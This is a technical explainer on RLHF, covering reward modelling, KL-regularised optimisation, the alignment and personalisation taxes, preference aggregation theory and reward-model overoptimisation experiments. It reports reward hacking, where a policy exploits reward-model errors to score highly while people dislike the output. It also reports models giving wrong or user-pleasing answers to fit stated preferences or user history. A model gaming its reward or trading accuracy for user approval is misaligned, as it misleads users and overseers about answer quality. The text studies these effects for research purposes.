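# Trade-offs between general capability and user-preference fit in RLHF

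## How RLHF works, and how capability and preference fit are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will pick, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the second model scores highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out the three-stage version that became standard and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT.

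RLHF trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. *General capability* here means the model's performance on tasks that preference training did not target, such as arithmetic, factual recall, reading comprehension and code. *Preference fit* means how well the model's responses match what a stated group of users, or one user, wants.

Fitting a user's preference can make a model's answer wrong. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, was told that five added to four times an integer makes 277 and asked for the integer. The model wrote out the equation, subtracted 5 to get 272, divided by 4 and correctly answered 68. When the prompt also said that the user prefers straightforward and concise solutions, the model answered 62. It gave that number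 first, then the correct equation in brackets, followed by the same wrong solution. It left out the subtraction and division, and because a language model writes from left to right, it had produced 62 before doing any working.

Nobody retrained the model between those two answers, so the case illustrates the tension but does not show whether RLHF causes it. Judging that requires understanding the training procedure in some detail.

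### The three stages

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model is a *policy*: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the policy to imitate good answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whose demonstrations went into a training set of some 13,000 prompts. The objective is

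$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $D_{\text{demo}}$ is the set of prompts with their demonstrated responses and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The policy that comes out of this stage later serves as the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to write down. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out in their survey of the statistics of the method. So the second stage collects comparisons and fits a *reward model* to them. This is usually a language model whose final layer gives way to one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The link between that number and human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians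 have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if the reward for $y_w$ is higher by 1, and to about 88% if it is higher by 2.

Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine responses to rank, and a ranking of $K$ responses yields $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs: six pairs from four responses, 36 from nine. The reward model's parameters $\theta$ then minimise

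$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the response the labeller ranked higher and $y_l$ the one ranked lower. Only differences appear in this loss. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, so a reward has no natural zero and is no measure of absolute quality.

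A comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised the reader to check a recent source. The person chose the second answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious. A reward model has to estimate from many such labels how much each of those properties counted.

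In the third stage the policy, with parameters $\phi$, trains against the finished reward model:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

$\rho$ is the distribution of training prompts, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the second term. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which measures in nats how far the policy's responses have moved. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the policy always gives a kind of reply that the reference model gives one time in ten, and chooses among replies of that kind as the reference model does, the divergence is $\log 10$, about 2.3 nats. The usual algorithm for this stage, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses, scores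 them and changes the parameters in small steps. The main version of InstructGPT added the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log \pi_\phi(x)]$ to its objective, which rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ well; $\gamma$ sets the term's weight.

Without that extra term, the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

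with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal policy is the reference model with its responses reweighted. If one response beats another by $\beta$ in reward, its odds against the other grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. A small $\beta$ therefore lets slight differences in the learned score overturn the reference model's habits.

General capabilities such as arithmetic and reading enter the RLHF objective only indirectly, through whatever labellers notice when they compare answers and through the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the reference model. The KL divergence is averaged over the training prompts $\rho$, so the penalty doesn't measure changes on kinds of task that never occur among them, even though training still changes parameters those tasks depend on.

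Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shortens the process by solving the last formula for the reward, which turns out to be $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels in any comparison of two responses. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss on the comparisons themselves,

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

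and the policy $\pi$ trains on it directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

### The average labeller and the single user

The reward function $r(x,y)$ takes a prompt and a response as inputs, but nothing about the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which user A prefers a formal reply to a casual one and user B prefers the reverse. A shared reward model scores the two replies about equally and satisfies neither user. If a share $p$ of the comparisons favours the formal reply, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gap is zero when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.85 when $p = 0.7$. In the second case, the third stage pushes the policy towards formal replies for everybody, including users who prefer casual ones.

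A personalised reward model replaces $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ is what the system knows about one user, such as a profile or a few earlier choices. It estimates that user's preferences rather than the average across users. Liu and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which some models give each annotator $j$ a reliability $\kappa_j$ and write the preference probability as $\sigma\big(\kappa_j\,[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)]\big)$. A careless annotator gets a small $\kappa_j$ and noisier choices, but as long as $\kappa_j$ is positive, all annotators share the same underlying ranking of responses. Representing someone who actually prefers the casual reply therefore requires a different $r$, not just a different $\kappa_j$.

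In practice, "the average" is also the average of a particular group. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, and the contractors had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts had wanted. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and the remaining disagreement could be noise, real differences in taste, or both. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the learned reward carries over to similar workers, but it is weak evidence about the public because the same firms supplied both groups.

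Preference or safety training in general can reduce a model's general capability, a loss called the *alignment tax*. Fitting the model to a particular user can also reduce its capability or safety, a loss called the *personalisation tax*. A method that removes one loss does not necessarily reduce the other.

### Measuring preference fit and capability

Preference accuracy, the simplest measure of fit, is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the person chose. Random guessing would get 50%. The 72.4% and 69.6% above are preference accuracies for a group.

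*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures fit to individual users with 2,830 pairs of answers, in which one answer meets a given user's criteria and the other was written to avoid them. The best reward model reached 75.94% in its best subject area. By default the reward models did not receive the user's profile, so this score mostly shows how far general taste overlaps with personal taste. Human raters also gave the rejected answers slightly lower marks for general quality (4.30 to 4.55 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen ones), so a general-purpose scorer could use quality to help tell them apart. The top-scoring model, Gemini-3-Flash, had also written both sets of answers.

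Preference accuracy measures the reward model, while the policy is usually measured by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to that of a fixed baseline. The judge may be a person or, more cheaply, another language model. A win rate depends on the baseline, the prompts and the judge, so it means little unless all three are stated. In InstructGPT's best-known result, labellers preferred it to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Those labellers were OpenAI's own contractors, judging prompts of the kind its customers sent. Win rates also partly reflect capability, because a judge who checks the answers will mark down wrong ones, although a hurried judge may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone.

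Task benchmarks use questions with known answers, so they don't need a judge. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K has grade-school math word problems. To check for an alignment tax, researchers compare a model's scores before and after preference training. These scores don't measure how much a drop matters to users. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers did with their models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

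RewardBench and its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), test the reward model, but they are easy to confuse with these tests because both benchmarks include mathematics and the successor adds a section on factual accuracy. In *RewardBench 2*, the reward model scores four ready-made answers to each of 1,865 prompts, so no policy has to write anything during the test. On most prompts, the reward model earns a point when it gives the one right answer the highest score.

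Whether a good RewardBench score leads to a good policy depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling, where a fixed policy writes several responses (here, 16) and the reward model picks one. Benchmark scores and results on tasks such as GSM8K correlated at 0.87. In PPO training, which they ran with 17 reward models, the link was much weaker. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, and some of the highest scorers gave poor results because they started from a different fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 than the policy did. A high RewardBench score is therefore no evidence that a policy has kept its general capability. Preference training may raise or lower that capability. In the same experiments, the starting policy averaged 54.1 across nine tasks, and a DPO-trained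 version of it averaged 60.3.

### Three things that go by the name of "tax"

Ouyang and colleagues use "alignment tax" to mean lower performance, after alignment training, on tasks that people may care about. The term describes a drop in scores, which at least three different events can cause.

RLHF training may overwrite information the model learned earlier. The parameters that change to fit labellers' preferences are also used for translation and factual recall, and if they change enough, no rewording of the question will recover the old answer. Establishing this loss requires showing that the model still fails with different prompts, with worked examples, and under a scorer that tolerates odd formatting, so one bad benchmark run is not enough.

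Often the model still has the ability but no longer shows it. In the Mistral example, the model had the same parameters when it answered 62 as when it answered 68. Okite and colleagues also found a problem with answer format. Their prompts asked for one of several lettered options, and adding a user preference raised the rate of replies with no readable letter by more than 40% in eight of twelve models. They used a second model to match such replies to the options, so that a right answer in the wrong form still counted. Stricter scoring would have counted these replies as lost knowledge. *When Personalization Misleads* describes models that answer factual questions to fit a user's history instead of the truth, and reduces the errors with an adjustment made while the model is running. If such a correction works without retraining, the model probably never lost the knowledge.

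The remaining possibility is that the policy has exploited the reward model. Write the learned reward as $\hat r(x,y) = u(x,y) + e(x,y)$, where $u$ is what people would truly prefer and $e$ is the reward model's error. Training searches for responses with a high $\hat r$, which can come from a high $u$ or a large positive $e$. A harder search finds more responses that score well because of error, particularly because the policy drifts towards text unlike anything in the comparisons that trained the reward model. According to Liu and colleagues, the typical results are repetitive, wordy or stylistically overdone answers that score well but that people dislike. Best-of-N sampling can go wrong in the same way without any training of the policy, because a larger N gives more chances to find a response that the reward model overrates.

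*Overoptimisation* means pushing the learned reward past the point where true preference stops rising. It is an unusual kind of alignment tax. When ability is lost or hidden, users may at least get answers they like better, but overoptimisation lowers preference fit too, so nobody benefits. The problem does not show up in the training record, because the learned reward keeps rising throughout. Detecting it requires new comparisons by people, or by a stand-in for them that the policy has not trained against.

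## Theoretical arguments about the cost of optimising one set of preferences

A reward model that describes one user perfectly can still produce a policy that serves other users badly or gets worse at something this user never asked about. This differs from overoptimisation, which requires an error in the reward model. The size of the loss depends on how strongly training optimises the reward and how closely the competing aims align. For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is simple enough to calculate both effects exactly.

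### Why a weak KL penalty narrows the policy

For one prompt, and with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ for the strength of the KL penalty, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The solution stated earlier, in the same notation, is

$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

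Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \lambda\log Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels the reference distribution and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \lambda\log Z \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the result this way for a finite set of responses. Statisticians call the operation exponential tilting, and physicists call the result the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived the same solution by 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

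A reward lead of 0.2 multiplies a response's odds against another by $e^{0.2/\lambda}$, which is 1.2 when $\lambda = 1$, 7.4 when $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 485 million when $\lambda = 0.01$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward, even if another response scores almost as high. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that maximising reward with no penalty collapses the model into a degenerate distribution. Any positive $\lambda$ leaves some probability on every response that the reference model could give, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves, but that probability may be too small to matter.

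A large $\lambda$ also favours some users over others, because it preserves the reference model's bias towards certain responses. Suppose people are evenly split between two responses, so that the learned rewards are equal, but the reference model gives the first 99 times as often as the second. Tilting leaves those odds at 99 to 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", in which an unbalanced reference model makes the policy discard a minority's preference altogether.

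### An example with two users and three responses

Suppose that a reference model gives responses A, B and C equally often. User 1 values them at 1, 0.8 and 0, and user 2 values them at 0, 0.8 and 1. Each user gets 0.60 on average. Training for user 1 with $\lambda = 1$ gives the responses weights of $e^{1}$, $e^{0.8}$ and $e^{0}$, or 2.72, 2.23 and 1, which normalise to probabilities of 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17.

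| Policy | Probability of A, B, C | Value to user 1 | Value to user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Trained for user 1, λ = 1 | 0.46, 0.37, 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Trained for user 1, λ = 0.1 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00004 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Trained for the users' average, λ = 0.1 | 0.045, 0.91, 0.045 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, user 2's favourite response comes up about once in 25,000 samples, although the policy has moved only 0.73 nats from the reference model. The probability of B, a compromise that both users like, also falls from 33% to 12%.

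In the last row, a policy trained for the average gives each user about 0.20 less than their own policy would (0.77 against 0.98). A policy trained for user 1 gives user 2 far less, about 0.88 below what user 2's own policy would give.

User 2 need not be a person. If the second set of values measured factual accuracy, the third row would show an alignment tax: the trained policy pleases its user and is usually wrong. Such a loss is not inevitable, however. Consider a third user who values the responses at 0.8, 1 and 0. This user's favourite is B, not A, but training for user 1 with $\lambda = 0.1$ raises the third user's average from 0.60 to 0.82. In general, for any other aim $g$,

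$$\frac{d}{d(1/\lambda)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_r}(r, g).$$

Optimising a policy more strongly for a reward improves a second aim as long as the policy's higher-reward responses also tend to do better on that aim, and harms it once those responses tend to do worse.

### Gans on where preferences belong

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) asks whether developers should build preferences into a model during training or apply them to its output afterwards. The paper's theorems about RLHF rest on different mathematics from its theorems about binary prediction.

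The RLHF results start with a favourable case. If the reward is exactly the quality that users care about, and that remains the objective, RLHF cannot lower expected value at any $\lambda$. The "capability tax" appears when objectives vary. Each response $z$ has scores $q(z)$ on several criteria, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and style, and the reward is a weighted sum, $r_w(z) = w\cdot q(z)$. Developers train with weights $w$, but some uses call for different weights $w'$. Suppose that each weighting has a single best response and that the two differ. Then, for a small enough $\lambda$, the trained policy earns less on average than a system that waits to learn the weights and picks the best response the reference model could have given. The proof follows from the tilt: as $\lambda$ shrinks, the policy almost always gives the response that is best for $w$, whatever the user now needs.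 The tax under $w'$ is the gap

$$\max_z r_{w'}(z) - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[r_{w'}(z)\big].$$

This gap measures how far a model falls short of an ideal, whereas an alignment tax measures how far it drops from its starting point. In the example above, the reference model already has a gap of 0.40 for user 2, because it samples responses instead of picking the best. The third user has a gap of 0.18 after training, which counts as a tax in Gans's sense even though this user is better off than before. The theorem therefore shows that training for one objective can leave scores on others below the ideal, but it doesn't establish that those scores will drop.

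The ideal system also has to process every response, so the practical version is best-of-N sampling. If it draws four responses from the reference model, user 2 can expect 0.95, compared with only 0.32 if it draws four from the policy trained for user 1 with $\lambda = 0.1$. The strongest reason for applying preferences afterwards is that a broad model gives a later selector enough variety to serve many objectives. In this case, doing so requires generating four times as much text. The selector also needs information about what the user wants, and *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) shows that this can't always be learned. For rewards that only mark responses good or bad, the paper proves that finite preference data is enough only if a certain complexity measure of the possible rewards is finite.

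Gans also considers a faulty reward, $r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is true quality, $s$ is a spurious feature that raters rewarded, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the reference model gives three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response scores highest. The reference model's average quality is 0.743, but the trained policy's quality falls to 0.4 as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

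With the same numbers and a moderate $\lambda$ of 0.04, quality rises to about 0.86. It drops below its starting point only when $\lambda$ is under about 0.008. Best-of-N sampling with this reward also overoptimises. Picking from four samples of the reference model gives an average quality of 0.84, but picking from 16 gives 0.76 and picking from 100 gives only 0.47.

The binary results concern models that estimate the probability $q$ of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a reply is safe to show. If a false alarm costs $c_{\text{FP}}$ and a missed case costs $c_{\text{FN}}$, the best rule is to act when $q$ is at least $c_{\text{FP}}/(c_{\text{FP}}+c_{\text{FN}})$. Developers can train for accurate probabilities and then apply this threshold, or weight the training loss by the two costs. The two approaches are equivalent if learning is free. Gans assumes that learning is costly and that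 weighting the loss makes fine distinctions less worthwhile to learn, so the weighted model's probabilities cluster closer to the average.

Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 7 and a missed case a loss of 3, so that a user should act only when the probability of a case is above 0.7. An unweighted model predicts 0.2 or 0.8 equally often, and a user who acts on the 0.8s has an average loss of 1.0. A weighted model that predicts 0.4 or 0.6 never reaches the threshold, so its user never acts and has an average loss of 1.5. No later adjustment can recover the distinction that the weighted model failed to learn. Under these assumptions, preference-free training does at least as well for every decision problem that depends on the outcome, whatever the losses assigned to each error.

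The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Gans shows that, for a standard weighted loss, the condition on fine distinctions holds only if neither weight exceeds 1. Otherwise, preference weighting may instead make the model more informative. The theorem also requires that the possible trained models can be ranked from less to more informative, which Gans considers implausible for a system that generates whole texts. It therefore applies to the classifiers and scorers around a language model, but not to the language model that RLHF changes.

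Building preferences in can be the better choice for both kinds of system. For RLHF, Gans favours it when the objective is stable and the reward accurate, or when drawing and comparing several responses would take too long. For binary prediction, the relevant cost is the user's attention. Let $V_0$ and $V_1$ be the expected value of decisions made with the preference-free and the preference-weighted model, $I_0$ and $I_1$ the information in their predictions, and $c$ the cost to the user of absorbing a unit of information. If people use both tools, the weighted model wins when

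$$c\,(I_0 - I_1) > V_0 - V_1.$$

Gans cites a study of radiologists who often overrode well-calibrated AI predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. But the inequality matters only if the output can't be presented to users in a different form. A designer who keeps the better model and groups its predictions into a few risk bands can save users' attention without losing what the model learned. In the later *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, Bryan and Gans (2026) find that maximising a model's overall accuracy is generally not the best way to train it when people combine its predictions with their own checks and other sources.

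### Why one reward cannot represent users who disagree

Gans takes the weights as given, but RLHF has to infer them from comparisons, usually without knowing which user made each one. If users disagree, this inference can fail even with unlimited data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study a population of user types, each with its own reward. Each type's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but the combined choices of several types generally don't, so no single reward reproduces the population's choices.

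A single policy needs some way to combine different users' rewards. Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging them. Rewards have no natural zero, so the result of a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off user" would depend on where each user's zero was set. Moving those zeros would not change how policies rank by average reward.

With enough data, standard RLHF and DPO rank responses not by this average but by how often each one beats the alternatives in the dataset, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of user judge short, medium and long summaries. The first type values them at 0, 1 and 4, the second at 4, 1 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. Yet a medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against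 either alternative, so training favours medium summaries even though no type values them above 1. This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens at its ends, so a very strong preference raises the win rate only slightly more than a strong one.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn to rank responses by average reward without information about the annotators. Suppose that in one population everyone values response X above Y by 0.4. In another, four users in five value X higher by 1.1 and the fifth values Y higher by 6. X wins about 60% of comparisons in both populations, but the average reward favours X in the first and Y in the second. Linking two judgements by the same person is enough to correct the ranking approximately. When every user type judges every pair, a method can recover the right policy, but only with a loss that discards every pair on which the types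 disagree. In a test with simulated users who cared only about length, that loss raised a fine-tuned Llama model's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses how much average utility an alignment method can lose in the worst case. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers. It assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(b\,[u(x)-u(y)]\big)$, where a larger $b$ means more decisive choices. If each user gives one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about $b/2$. At $b = 5$ this is about 2.5, so in the worst case the policy delivers at most about 40% of the best achievable average utility. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy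 to win at least half the votes against any other policy, roughly attains this limit. RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $b$ once the KL limit applies. These bounds are for the least favourable population, so they don't predict the loss for a typical one.

### When disagreement helps the learner

If the system knows which user made each choice, disagreement between users becomes useful information. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) models user $i$'s reward as $\langle v_i, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\phi$ describes a response by features that all users share and $v_i$ contains the user's weight on each feature. The system has to learn both $\phi$ and $v_i$. If every user cared equally about formality and brevity, the system could learn only the sum of the two features from their choices. With users whose weights differ, it can tell the features apart.

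Kang proves that a learner that acts on its current estimates, without deliberately experimenting, has a limited total loss however long it runs if users' weights cover all the features that could change somebody's best response. If the weights don't cover those features, the worst-case total loss for a broad class of learners grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. In simulations with ten varied users, most of the loss came early and the total then levelled off. The simulations did not include a population without enough variety, so they don't test the result about continued growth.

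The theorems also assume that every user's best response beats the runner-up by a fixed margin under every model the learner considers possible. This assumption may contribute more to the results than diversity does. If two of these models gave all users nearly the same scores, the fixed margin would make them recommend the same responses, so confusing them would do no harm. Kang's theorem for previously collected data gets an equally good learning rate without relying on diversity. The work makes a good case that varied users help a system learn shared features, but a weaker case that the system needs them. It covers a fixed set of known users and leaves open how well the system would serve a new one.

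### The case for learning individual preferences

In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that because people disagree in this way, training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. Gârbacea calls personalisation a "genuine Pareto improvement" because people with minority tastes gain and nobody else loses. Gârbacea rejects the objection that developers should improve reasoning and factual accuracy first, arguing that the goals don't compete because small per-user add-ons to a capable model need few extra resources. Gârbacea adds that a model whose answers don't suit its user's expertise fails that user whatever its benchmark scores. Gârbacea would limit personalisation to matters like tone, length and level of detail, and keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

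The three-response example supports part of this, since each user gets 0.98 from a separate policy and 0.77 from a shared one. Gans's theorem supports the complaint about pooled rewards, but it also counts against training a separate policy for each user. Such a policy is still tilted towards one set of weights, and Gârbacea stresses that the same person wants different things when exploring a topic and when making an urgent decision. If user 1's needs changed to those of user 2, user 1's policy would give them 0.10. Gans's argument therefore favours the methods in Gârbacea's survey that apply preferences at the time of use, such as by putting them in the prompt, over those that train them into the model.

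The claim that nobody loses also depends on whether style and accuracy are separable. Suppose a model gives long answers 80% of the time, and that its long answers are right 95% of the time and its short ones 60%. Its overall accuracy is 88%. Training it for a user who prefers short answers by 0.36 in reward, with $\lambda = 0.1$, shifts the policy to about 90% short answers. Accuracy falls to about 63%, although the user expressed no preference about accuracy. If short and long answers had been equally reliable, the same training would not have changed accuracy. Mistral's wrong answer of 62 to the equation, after the prompt asked for concision, shows that style and accuracy can be linked in practice.

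Gârbacea proposes limits on personalisation that define what a system should preserve, but rewarding brevity won't preserve it unless another part of the system checks the answers. The argument that add-ons need little computing and storage does not establish how they affect accuracy. The 15–30% gains that the paper cites come from LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks, so they cannot show whether other abilities suffered.

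### What the theory leaves out

All the results about tilting treat each prompt separately. Gölz and colleagues explicitly assume a policy flexible enough to take the best distribution for every prompt, and they set aside how preferences learned on one prompt carry over to another. Under this assumption, if all possible responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the policy keeps the reference distribution for that prompt exactly. So if a user's preferences concern only the tone of emails, and the reward is flat on all other prompts, the theory predicts no change in the model's arithmetic.

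Real policies use the same parameters for emails and arithmetic. Let $L_{\text{pref}}$ be the loss that preference training minimises and $L_{\text{task}}$ the loss on some other task. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the second loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{task}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{task}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{pref}}.$$

If the gradients for the preference and the task point in opposing directions, each step towards the preference makes the model slightly worse at the task, and over many steps the model can lose what it had learned. None of the theorems above covers this mechanism, which could lower scores even if every user agreed and the reward model were perfect.

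Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, treat the alignment tax as forgetting of this kind. They project the gradients of safety training to avoid changing general abilities, and prove that their method preserves those abilities while still improving safety. This guarantee is useful only if the projected updates can still improve safety enough. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* gives some reason to doubt that they can, because it found no set of directions, in models' parameters or internal activity, that governed safety alone. Directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened unsafe behaviour.

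Tasks that nobody's preference data covers are harder still, because the theorems assume the reward of every response is known, while a real reward model has to extrapolate to unfamiliar prompts. Developers can also protect or measure only the abilities they think to check. The theory offers little guidance on how many comparisons are needed to learn one person's reward well, and it assumes that reward stays fixed while the policy trains, which is not the case in joint training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly treats the measured alignment tax as a property of a particular training recipe, class of model and set of tests, rather than a fundamental constraint.

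## Experiments with a simulated judge

Finding when overoptimisation begins requires new comparisons throughout training, which are expensive to collect from people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of the human judge.

The large model, known as the gold reward model, scores two responses to a prompt, and the higher-scoring one counts as preferred. A smaller reward model, the proxy, is trained on these labels just as an ordinary reward model is trained on people's choices. The experimenters then optimise the policy against the proxy alone. They also score the policy's responses with the gold model, but don't use those scores to train it. If the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the proxy must be wrong, because the gold score is the true preference by definition.

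Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth for testing. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most of their policies had 1.2 billion. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 sampled answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado highest. The top proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34.

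### The rise and fall of the gold score

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow a regular curve. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N sampling they calculated it as $\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$, which is 5.9 nats for $N = 1{,}000$. With the starting policy's average score set to zero, the curves that fitted were

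$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and $b$ sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh that gain. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gold score returns to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-N and at $e$ times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. In terms of KL, a best-of-N policy that peaks at 4 nats would be no better than the starting policy at 16 nats. A reinforcement-learning policy with the same peak would be no better than the starting policy at about 30 nats.

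Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-N formula using values of $N$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to $N = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. They didn't test the reinforcement-learning formula this way, and it can't hold near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, one value of $a$ fitted proxies of every size, while $b$ fell steadily as the proxy grew, so the policy could train for longer and reach a higher gold score before that score declined. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL. This comparison covered only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger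 models.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size barely beat guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. New data helped more than repeated passes over the same data. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

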